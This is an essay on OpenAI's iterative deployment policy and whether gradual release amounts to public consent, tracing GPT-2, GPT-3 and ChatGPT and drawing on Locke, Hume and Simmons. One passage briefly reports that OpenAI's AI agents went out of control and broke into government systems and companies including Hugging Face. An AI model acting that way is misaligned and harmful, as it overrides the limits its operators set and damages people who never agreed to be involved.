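# Iterative deployment and public consent to AI

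## How OpenAI came to release its systems step by step

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, releases a series of increasingly capable AI systems to the public and uses what it learns from each to prepare the next. It calls this policy iterative deployment. The company argues that engineers discover things in real use that they cannot discover in a laboratory, and that gradual release gives society time to understand AI and adjust to it. OpenAI has also written several times, in fairly strong terms, that the public should have a say in the big decisions about AI. Some people infer from these ideas that a public which has received each system, got used to it and complained about it has in some sense agreed to the next one. OpenAI does not draw that conclusion in the texts where it sets out the policy. Whether gradual release could still stand in for the public's agreement depends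 partly on what OpenAI did and wrote between 2019 and 2026.

### Models and ways of releasing them

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside it, called parameters or weights, until its predictions improve. A model that predicts well enough can also summarise an article, answer a question or write code.

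Developers can release a model in different ways. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The developer can then watch the traffic and cut a customer off. A chat product such as ChatGPT works much the same way underneath, but the user needs only a browser. The companies that develop the most capable systems of their time are called frontier labs, and the most important ones here are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

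### GPT-2 in stages, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It could write several coherent paragraphs on a topic, though often only after a few tries, and it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would not publish the full model because it worried people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and produce abuse and spam in bulk. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

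Many researchers disliked this. Critics thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The Gradient, an AI magazine, published an open letter titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*.

In May OpenAI published a larger version and called its approach "staged release", which it defined as "the gradual release of a family of models over time", with pauses for people to assess the models and discuss what they meant for society. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's earlier stance of simply withholding the larger versions. OpenAI published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions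 under private agreements.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account of those nine months, gives two purposes for the delay. The first was to let OpenAI use findings about the smaller models when deciding about the larger ones. The second was to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the general public time to get used to trusting what it read a little less. OpenAI makes the same claim about society's adaptation today. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse in online forums but no sign of anybody carrying it out, though they cautioned that states and other skilled actors are hard to observe.

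The partners' results were less reassuring. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that people in a Cornell University survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI counted the small increase over the 774-million-parameter version (6.72) as a reason to go ahead. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

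By then the delay was becoming less effective. OpenAI had disclosed in August that it knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Staging a release gains time only while others cannot, or choose not to, publish the same thing. A leak can also cut a staged release short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

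During 2019, OpenAI consulted other AI developers, activists against online abuse, and companies that disinformation campaigns might target, among others. It also testified in Congress. The company itself made the decision at each stage.

### GPT-3 behind an access programme, 2020

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it offered the model through an API, to approved customers only. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research; the models were so large that few outsiders could have run them anyway; and it could respond to misuse by adjusting access, which is impossible once a model's weights are public. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before it went live, asking who the end users were and how open-ended the application was. In September, when it announced that it was also licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft, the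 company said it had received tens of thousands of requests for access (OpenAI, 2020). In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, described an open language model planned for 2025 as the company's first since GPT-2.

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages by publishing larger and larger versions, each to everyone at once. With GPT-3, it instead gave access to a growing number of customers, and it could withdraw that access.

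Nearly two years later, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with the policy researcher Miles Brundage as first author. It contains probably the most concrete evidence in OpenAI's early texts that developers learn things from a system's use that they would not have guessed. The staff had prepared for political disinformation. They stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but the cases included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which had not featured much in their plans. They had also capped the length of the model's output because they thought long misleading articles were the main threat. A pilot study then showed that the cap made little difference to the number of violations.

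OpenAI had learned much less about the effects on society at large. It wrote that it lacked a good understanding of the net effect on jobs, and that its internal studies of social impact had often left it with more questions than answers. By then it had ended the waiting list, and individuals in the countries it served could sign up.

### ChatGPT, 30 November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a conversational model from the GPT-3.5 series, on a public website, free of charge. OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview", meant to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. In a section of the launch announcement headed "Iterative deployment", the company presented ChatGPT as the latest step in that policy and said it hoped to apply the lessons to more capable systems. Users could flag bad answers and enter a contest for the most useful feedback, with prizes of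 up to $500 in API credit. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the release "an early demo" and "very much a research release" that day, in messages reproduced by Willison (2025).

OpenAI already had a more capable model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from 2026, Brockman recalled that GPT-4 had finished training that August. The company wanted to test its servers before releasing GPT-4 the following March, and ChatGPT was a way to do that. Brockman did not expect much of it as a product, since OpenAI had needed to pay its roughly 200 early testers to use it. His account adds a motive that the announcement left out.

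The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Those who did ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023). ChatGPT reached a million in five days. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) reports estimates by the investment bank UBS of 57 million users by the end of December and about 100 million monthly users by the end of January. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million, and Instagram took two and a half years. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported UBS's judgement that no consumer application had ever grown faster. UBS's figures are estimates, not OpenAI's counts, though nobody seems to doubt the order of magnitude. By the 2026 interview, Brockman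 was speaking of a billion users.

Compared with the GPT-3 programme this was a very large step. OpenAI had planned a small one.

### The rationale in three texts

OpenAI published its fullest early statement of the policy, *Planning for AGI and beyond* (Altman, 2023), on 24 February 2023, twelve weeks after the launch. The text describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argues that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one because people and institutions would have time to understand what is happening, experience the good and bad sides for themselves, and put regulation in place. People could also collectively "figure out what they want while the stakes are relatively low".

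The same text contains the promise that later readers have held against the company. Under the heading "The long term", OpenAI wrote that there should be "great scrutiny" of every attempt to build AGI and "public consultation for major decisions". For the nearer future it made a smaller offer, to experiment with gathering outside input on how people may use AI. It also said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm from releases shifted, for instance because they were speeding up an unsafe race. At the start of the text, it had ruled out stopping the development of AGI forever, which it considered neither possible nor desirable for society.

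Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) linked release to public voice more closely than any of the three main texts did. The company wrote that everyone the technology affects "should have a significant say in how AI develops further", and that iterative deployment had helped bring people into that conversation by giving them first-hand experience of the tools. This means that release prepares people to take part, not that release or use is itself how they take part.

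By early March 2025, the emphasis had moved to safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes two ways AGI might arrive. In a "discontinuous" world, it comes as a sudden leap, and developers can only practice for that moment by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. In a "continuous" world, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it used to hold the first view and now holds the second, and that in the continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Its reasons for releasing systems gradually still include giving society time to adapt, along with learning about misuse and giving people the benefits of AI.

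OpenAI still used the democratic language of 2023, but about a different subject. "Societies will have to find ways of democratically deciding about these trade-offs," it now wrote, meaning the disruptions that AI will bring. As examples of its own efforts, it named a grant programme for democratic input and its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, on which it invites comments. Both concern the behaviour of models, not whether or when to release them.

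*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April 2026, lists five principles for OpenAI. Under the first, "democratization", OpenAI must give everyone access to AI and ensure that key decisions go through democratic processes and are "not just made by AI labs". Iterative deployment appears under the fourth, resilience. Altman wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of capability, understand it and work out the way forward together, which takes time and "cannot be done in a vacuum". He added that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company will at times have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further.

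Over three years, the commitment to public decision-making moved from the long-term section of one text to the top of another. Its wording became firmer but no more specific, and none of the three texts names a body that could reject a release. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, a news report on the 2026 text, similarly complained that it was unclear how democratic decisions about AI would work while AI labs were spending millions on political lobbying.

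### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 text used GPT-2 as an example of its old way of thinking, in which "outsized caution" came from expecting AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had been closely involved in the GPT-2 release, objected in public. As Nolan reports, Brundage called the 2019 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Brundage also said that none of the caution had rested on expecting a leap. Brundage's larger fear was that if OpenAI now treated past concern as alarmism, anyone inside the company who wanted to hold back a future system would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it OpenAI would "just keep shipping".

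The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive. The February announcement is about fake news, impersonation and spam, and does not mention AGI. His "100%" is a bit generous, though, because in February OpenAI refused to release the full model and promised to reconsider, and it announced the plan to release in stages only in May. From then on, the procedure does look like small-scale iterative deployment, with findings about each model size informing the decision on the next.

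OpenAI may have conceded part of the point. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary from the same month, quotes the disputed passage as stating that the company "didn't release" GPT-2. The page now reads "initially didn't release", and it has "outsized caution" where the quoted version described caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI most likely edited the passage after publication.

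Altman returned to the episode in the 2026 principles. He wrote that the nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights was "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry", but that it led OpenAI to discover the strategy of iterative deployment. He now more or less accepts Brundage's history, in which GPT-2 is where the policy began and not an example of its opposite, but he does not accept Brundage's lesson. Altman judges the worry by how things turned out, while Brundage and Mowshowitz ask whether caution made sense before anyone knew. Mowshowitz adds that the whole purpose of releasing in steps is to find out while one can still pull back. I find nothing in the 2019 record to suggest that the harmless outcome was obvious in advance.

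In the 2025 text, OpenAI also wrote that the risks of some future model might become unacceptable, and that it might then restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had produced. Some outsiders still read the text as Brundage did. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that the approach was "reckless experimenting on the public", which is a complaint about permission as much as safety.

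### How other frontier labs release

Restricting a model to trusted users first has since become common among OpenAI's competitors, at least for models that are good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic first released its Mythos class of models as a restricted preview, and made wider access depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. In June 2026 it decided that its safeguards were sufficient and released Claude Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also released Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers under a programme it runs with the US government. Axios notes that OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable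 models.

Google also released a model in stages that autumn. A select group of cybersecurity defenders received Gemini 4 Carbon in late October 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). On 10 November, the company opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, though consumers needed a subscription starting at $100 a month in the United States (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The paying public got access about two weeks after the defenders, whereas OpenAI had taken nine months to go from the first version of GPT-2, a far weaker model, to the last.

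## The argument that gradual release is better than sudden release

OpenAI defends iterative deployment on four grounds and tends not to separate them. In 2025 it wrote, in a single sentence, that releasing systems step by step teaches the company about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and puts the benefits of AI into people's hands. The fourth ground, from *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), is that a gradual transition lets people work out collectively what they want.

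The first three grounds could all hold even if nobody had asked the public. In November 2026 Altman defended the policy after OpenAI's AI agents had gone out of control and broken into government systems and several companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He called the incidents lessons and said that the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story. OpenAI may well have learned a great deal from the incidents, but the victims had not agreed to be involved. People can also have plenty of time to prepare for something they never wanted, or benefit from something they would have voted against. Only the fourth ground concerns what the public wants, so only it bears on consent.

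### The argument in five steps

OpenAI has not set out the fourth ground as a formal argument. Pieced together from its texts of 2023 to 2026, it runs roughly like this:

1. A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one.
2. Releasing each system in turn makes the transition gradual.
3. Experience of AI gives people an understanding that descriptions cannot.
4. People who understand AI give developers feedback and press governments for laws.
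5. The feedback and the laws steer what developers build next.

If all five are true, the public influences AI as it develops. This amounts to consent only if influencing each system also counts as agreeing to the next one, so that nobody needs to ask the public separately.

OpenAI does not take that further step in its texts, but a few sentences come close enough to explain why readers infer it. The closest is in a footnote to the 2023 text about why the company gave up its early plan to release everything. Altman (2023) wrote there that OpenAI could best ensure that "what gets built is what society collectively wants" by helping people understand what is happening, though he conceded in brackets that there was "a lot of nuance and conflict here". His line in the 2026 principles about society working out the way forward together is easy to read the same way. That August he told a podcaster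 that "society and the model will evolve together". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) interpreted this to mean that social choices, not the wishes of a few companies, should set AI's direction.

Even the footnote is about society getting what it wants, not agreeing to it. A surgeon who correctly guesses which operation a patient would choose, and performs it without asking, still doesn't have the patient's consent. OpenAI has also kept asking for public decisions in addition to release. The 2023 text called for public consultation on major decisions, which would be pointless if release had already settled them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks, and that democratically accountable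 standards should replace this "private governance". This suggests that OpenAI does not treat people's use of AI as permission.

### Whether a gradual transition is better

The best case for the first premise is that small mistakes are easier to correct. OpenAI noted in 2023 that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and said it wanted to avoid situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". In November 2025, while interviewing OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he could not think of another field in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used both, noticed the failures and fixed them.

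Few people would dispute that gradual release is better if everything else stays the same. But in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued that a company which keeps producing more impressive systems also brings forward the date of the first dangerous one, which he calls "burning timeline". Gradual progress that starts now can therefore leave people less time than faster progress that starts later. A year before the essay, the forecasting site Metaculus had expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, around 2043. By the time he wrote, its forecast was 2031, which he thought might be an overreaction. On those numbers, researchers working out how to control AI had lost twelve of their twenty years.

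Altman answered this briefly in the 2023 text. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI arriving soon, followed by a slow "takeoff", the period between the first AGI and its much more powerful successors. The reasoning depends on what AI researchers call a compute overhang. If researchers stopped work for ten years while chip factories kept running, whoever then built the first AGI could use the accumulated hardware to make it vastly more capable almost at once. If they build it while hardware is still scarce, each further gain has to wait for new computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. In Alexander's illustration, researchers want as much time as possible between an AI with an IQ of 200, which they could study and perhaps enlist to help, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might be unable to handle.

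Readers have challenged this argument. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that even if AGI arrived very soon, developers would still have plenty of room to add hardware, so there would be an overhang anyway. Another asked why somebody worried about an overhang would later try to raise money for chip manufacturing. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* makes the same objection, which is hard to answer because, if a glut of chips makes the takeoff more abrupt, building more chip factories would too.

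Alexander also guessed at a second defence, which he had not checked with OpenAI. It was that a careful company with a two-year lead should save its lead for later, because two extra years of safety research will be worth more when there are dangerous systems to study. He doubted that such leads last, since several competitors had matched OpenAI's language models within months. He also noted that the plan would require the companies now hurrying to start acting responsibly just when the stakes and the profits were highest.

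None of this refutes the first premise, but OpenAI needs the stronger and much less obvious premise that a gradual transition is better even if the effort to make it gradual brings AGI closer.

### Whether release makes the transition gradual

If a developer withheld all its systems, their capabilities would get far ahead of what anyone outside had seen, and the public would encounter the whole difference on the day of release. Regular release keeps that difference small. If AI also improves smoothly, as OpenAI's "continuous" view of 2025 assumes, society faces a series of manageable changes. This argument is decent, and it is the strongest one for the second premise.

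Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, thought gradual release would fail because the size of the steps depends on the technology, not the release policy. OpenAI thanked him as one of the outside reviewers of its 2023 text, and he later published his line-by-line comments on Altman's draft. Where the draft preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one, Soares replied that releasing systems continuously would not really smooth out the sharp changes he expected. He thought these would come from an AI rapidly improving itself, which could happen whatever companies had released beforehand. He also doubted that releasing weak systems does much to prevent situations with only one chance to get it right, and suspected that the idea was a rationalisation for carrying on with enjoyable work. He wrote that developers could learn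 from their existing systems in other ways, such as studying what goes on inside them.

Altman did not change the sentence about gradual transitions, but the published text includes a concession on which he and Soares agreed. OpenAI wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could change the world "surprisingly quickly", and that even a transition with a slow start would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". If so, gradual release smooths the early part of the transition but helps least near the end, when the stakes are highest.

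People disagree about how likely a sudden leap is. In the LessWrong thread, several commenters who knew the arguments for very fast self-improvement found them implausible. One put the chance at 1 to 5%, arguing that the human brain is already near the limits on computation, so ordinary computers have little room to surpass it. Another replied that a system able to reprogram itself would find many obvious improvements to make. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was "not happening today", but that AI agents were doing some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. He also wrote that OpenAI was now endorsing some bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". The word "jump" is slightly at odds with the view that progress is continuous, although continuous progress can be fast enough to feel like a jump.

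Mowshowitz offered an objection that doesn't depend on a leap in capability. In his commentary on the 2025 text, he counted GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the later reasoning model o1 among the systems that had already felt like breaks with the past. But he worried more that precautions that work on one model may stop working on a later one. Even if capability grows steadily, it can pass the point at which a precaution fails.

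Alexander wrote that somebody who really wanted society to adjust would release one system, wait until society had adapted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and was already preparing to announce GPT-4. Alexander concluded that OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it wasn't doing lots of research in secret and releasing it all at once. The three texts that set out the policy do not make the date of a release depend on whether society has adapted.

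Altman came close to admitting a problem in a March 2024 podcast interview, published as Fridman's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He said progress felt "pretty continuous" to him, but Lex Fridman, the host, said that from outside it felt like a series of leaps. Altman replied that OpenAI's goal was the opposite of shocking the world, that "we're somehow missing the mark", and that perhaps it should release "even more iteratively". More iterative releases might satisfy Fridman, but they would not satisfy Alexander, because smaller steps at shorter intervals give society no more time.

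In August 2026 Altman said he had been wrong to expect much more disruption soon after GPT-4, because businesses need time to change their software, budgets and compliance procedures. He welcomed the delay, which he said would make the transition "smoother and slower", as SiliconANGLE reported. If he is right, much of the gradualness came from slow adoption by businesses rather than from gradual release. Businesses would presumably have been just as slow to adopt a system released without warning, unless it was capable enough to act without waiting for them.

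### Whether weak systems teach people about strong ones

Sutskever has probably made the best case for the third premise. After leaving OpenAI he founded Safe Superintelligence, which has concentrated on research and originally planned to build superintelligence without selling weaker systems first. In the interview with Patel, he said that reading an essay about what AI will do cannot compare with seeing an AI do it: "Communicate the AI, not the idea." He likened imagining future AI to imagining, while young, being old and frail. People can discuss it, but then they go back to a life in which it isn't true. He thought that most people who work on AI could not imagine it either. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, and he allowed that this might change his company's plans. His view deserves some weight because he was arguing against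 his own strategy.

But his comparison also shows how early experience can mislead. A forty-year-old with a bad knee has learned something about ageing, but may wrongly conclude that old age consists only of bad knees. Sutskever himself said that today's AI does not feel powerful because it makes mistakes, and he predicted that AI companies would become much more "paranoid" once it did. If these mistakes mislead even the people who build AI, they can easily reassure everyone else.

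OpenAI supplied some evidence for this worry three years after the launch of ChatGPT. It wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", and that the gap between how most people used AI and what existing systems could do was "immense". People who have not yet understood the current system from using it are in no position to judge the next one. A defender of gradual release can reply that they would know even less if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, and that must be true. Altman made a modest claim of this kind in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), that early versions let people "form intuitions".

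Researchers have a similar difficulty. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that what they learn from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The argument for saving a lead until later, as Alexander reconstructed it, depends on the stronger claim that weak systems teach researchers rather little. Someone who uses that argument to justify speed cannot also rely heavily on how much the public learns from weak systems.

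### From understanding to influence

The main reason to believe the fourth premise is that legislators seldom regulate things nobody has seen. Sutskever expected governments and the public to want to act as AI became visibly more powerful. Alexander described a related hope, which he called the fire alarm argument. In this argument, an AI will sooner or later do something really frightening, and it would be better if this happened five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before. OpenAI's conduct partly fits the premise. In September 2026 Lehane announced the company's support for four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on AI-enabled biological threats.

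Understanding can still come too late to be useful, or lead to no action. Alexander noted that a government might ignore an AI crisis or make it worse. Lehane himself wrote that time is running out to set up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions meant to govern it, which is roughly what one would expect if the fourth premise were failing.

A defender of the fifth premise can point out that a company that ignores its users loses them, and one that ignores the law risks punishment. OpenAI did change its safeguards when GPT-3's customers misused the model in ways its staff had not foreseen. But the public could have a great deal of influence over how a model behaves without having any over whether the company trains a bigger one. In 2023 OpenAI wanted society to agree on "extremely wide bounds" for how people may use AI, with individual users free to decide within them, but it had already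 ruled out permanently stopping the development of AGI.

### Secret development and other alternatives

Defenders of iterative deployment usually compare it with building in secret and releasing late. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI could have worked in secret until it reached GPT-5 but had instead shown people each version along the way. "AI and surprise don't go together," he said. He wanted the world to think about governance "before we're under the gun and have to make a rush decision".

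The case for gradual release is strong as an argument about public choice. If a company built AGI in secret, everyone else would learn of it only after the most important decision had been made, and the company might be too far ahead for anyone to reverse it. Early release at least gives people something to debate while they can still influence the outcome.

Some people also defend secrecy. Sutskever said that companies with products have to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs, while a company without products can wait until it is ready. Soares approved of doing AGI research behind closed doors when the developers believe that others would use the results unwisely. A late release can still be gradual. Sutskever told Patel that any plan would include a gradual rollout, and that the only question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door".

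Alexander pointed out that there are many options in between. A developer could wait for society to adapt between releases, or give each system to vetted users first, as Anthropic and Google have done with some of theirs. It could also show a system to legislators and the press without selling it. Sutskever's case for letting people see AI supports a public demonstration just as well as the release of a popular product. OpenAI itself listed other options in 2023, including independent review before a developer starts training a system, agreements to limit the growth of computing power, and public standards for when to stop a training run.

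By the end of November 2026, both OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, were talking about the speed of AI development. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Two weeks is a short wait, but a developer that can delay training can give the public more time without hiding anything from it, so being better than secrecy is a rather weak argument for iterative deployment.

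### The exit clause

In 2023, OpenAI promised to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if releases came to do more harm than good. It gave three examples of harm: empowering malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and "accelerating an unsafe race". In such a race, each developer moves faster or takes more risk because it expects its rivals to.

The mention of a race matters because a release can speed up a race even if the released system harms nobody. In 2023, one LessWrong commenter already believed that ChatGPT had done this. The clause also meets, at least in its wording, a demand that Mowshowitz later made. He thinks the policy works only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

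Soares had told Altman that the draft of this passage was too vague to understand. In the draft, OpenAI promised to change "our plans"; the published version adds "around continuous deployment". The addition makes the promise more specific but also narrower. OpenAI promised to reconsider how it releases systems, but did not mention whether it would keep building them.

The exit clause does not say who would decide that the balance had shifted, or how. It contains no measurement, threshold or outside judge, and its only subject is "we". Alexander raised this problem about a promise in OpenAI's Charter, an earlier statement of its principles. There OpenAI undertook to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter gave a rough trigger, typically a better-than-even chance of success within two years, while the exit clause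 gives none. Alexander asked who would judge the odds, decide what counts as AGI, and determine which rivals were safety-conscious. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He thought a legally binding promise to change course at 1.5 degrees of warming would be worth more, and he urged OpenAI to publish firmer triggers.

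A company in a race is also badly placed to judge whether the race has become unsafe. It loses ground if it slows down alone, so it always has a reason to think it is too early to slow down. Altman acknowledged this drawback in September 2026, when he backed calls for "pacing" AI development. He said it would be worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

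That month Lehane went further than the 2023 clause, which he did not mention, by including development as well as release. He wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as we have done before and as required per our preparedness framework", which is OpenAI's own set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He also asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, which would leave less of that decision to the company. Unless a law or an agreement sets such a standard, OpenAI decides for itself whether its releases have begun to do more harm than good, and people who believe this happened years ago can only try to persuade it.

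## What counts as consent to a technology

OpenAI judges for itself whether its releases do more harm than good, but it might still have the public's permission to make that judgment. People who say the public never agreed to AI, and those who say it obviously has, seldom explain what agreeing would involve. Philosophers have debated for more than three centuries whether people have consented to governments that never asked them, and much of what they worked out also applies to technology.

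### Permission and its lookalikes

Simmons's *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) defines consent as giving someone else a right to act where normally only you would be free to act. You also take on a duty not to interfere. If you let a neighbour cut through your garden, he may do something that would have been wrong without your consent, and you shouldn't lock the gate to stop him.

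Consent counts only if the person knows what they are agreeing to and agrees voluntarily, not under threat. Simmons requires both, and adds that consent must be intentional, although it can be insincere. Consent covers only what was agreed to, so letting a neighbour cross your land on foot does not let his cousin cross it on a motorbike. The person must also have had a real chance to refuse.

The power to withdraw consent is more disputed. Political philosophers have often treated consent as binding, like a promise, but under medical ethics, research volunteers may withdraw at any time. The medical rule suits technology better because companies keep changing products after people have accepted them, and people can't give informed consent to changes nobody has described yet.

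People often mistake other things for consent. If a neighbour crosses your land every morning and you say nothing because a row isn't worth it, you are acquiescing. If you think his route is sensible, you approve of it, but that gives him no right to walk there. If you would have said yes had he asked, your consent is hypothetical. If the council holds a hearing and makes the path a public right of way, it has given public authorisation, and he may cross without your agreement. The council answers to you along with everyone else, and its decision can be legitimate even if you voted against it.

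According to Simmons, the most developed version of hypothetical consent is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which judges a government by the limits rational people would place on it if they were founding it. This is a good way to find out whether an arrangement is fair, but it can't show that anybody agreed to it. Altman relied on something similar when he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he wanted ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view". Fortune (2025) reported that philosophers and ethicists advise on the model's rules, but Altman and OpenAI's board ultimately decide.

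### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

Very few people have expressly consented to a government, so anyone who thinks that governments rest on consent has to infer it from what people do. In *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels freely on its highway has tacitly consented to its government and must obey its laws.

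Locke held that the duty created by tacit consent "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a traveller who leaves owes nothing further. A foreigner can live quietly in a country for a lifetime without becoming a member, since only an express promise makes someone a member, and that promise lasts for life. Even on Locke's very generous account, then, tacit consent to one product would end when a person stopped using it and would not extend to its successor.

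In his 1748 essay *Of the Original Contract*, Hume argued that staying in a country counts as consent to its government only if people believe "that the matter depends on" their choice. Most people think they owe allegiance to their government because they were born there, so their staying doesn't express a choice. Many people also aren't free to leave, such as a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared the peasant to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and would drown if he jumped off. Nobody would say that the man freely accepts the captain's authority by staying on board.

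Hume did think people sometimes consent tacitly. His best example is a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. Unlike the sleeping passenger, the foreigner is informed and has an alternative.

Another passage in the essay bears more directly on gradual release. Hume observed that people first obey a new ruler out of fear and necessity, then get used to the ruling family over the years, and eventually accept it willingly. But they accept it because they think long possession of power has already given the ruler a right to rule, whether or not they consent. A public that has got used to AI could likewise welcome it sincerely while believing that its opinion makes no difference. Hume's rulers took power by force and OpenAI did not, so the comparison covers only the habit, which a long series of small releases also produces.

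Hume made the same distinction about the Revolution of 1688, which replaced one English king with another. A majority of about seven hundred people made that decision for nearly ten million. He didn't doubt that most of the ten million went along with it willingly, but asked whether the matter had been left "in the least, to their choice".

Hume's conclusion limits how far critics of AI companies can rely on his story of the ship. He called consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but thought it so rare that governments must have some other justification as well. If he is right, the public's lack of consent to something is not enough to show that it is illegitimate.

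### When silence counts

Simmons gives the clearest modern account of when people can consent without saying anything. In his example, a chairman announces at the end of a board meeting that the next one will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and that attendance is compulsory. He asks if there are any objections. Nobody speaks, and their silence counts as consent just as saying "aye" would.

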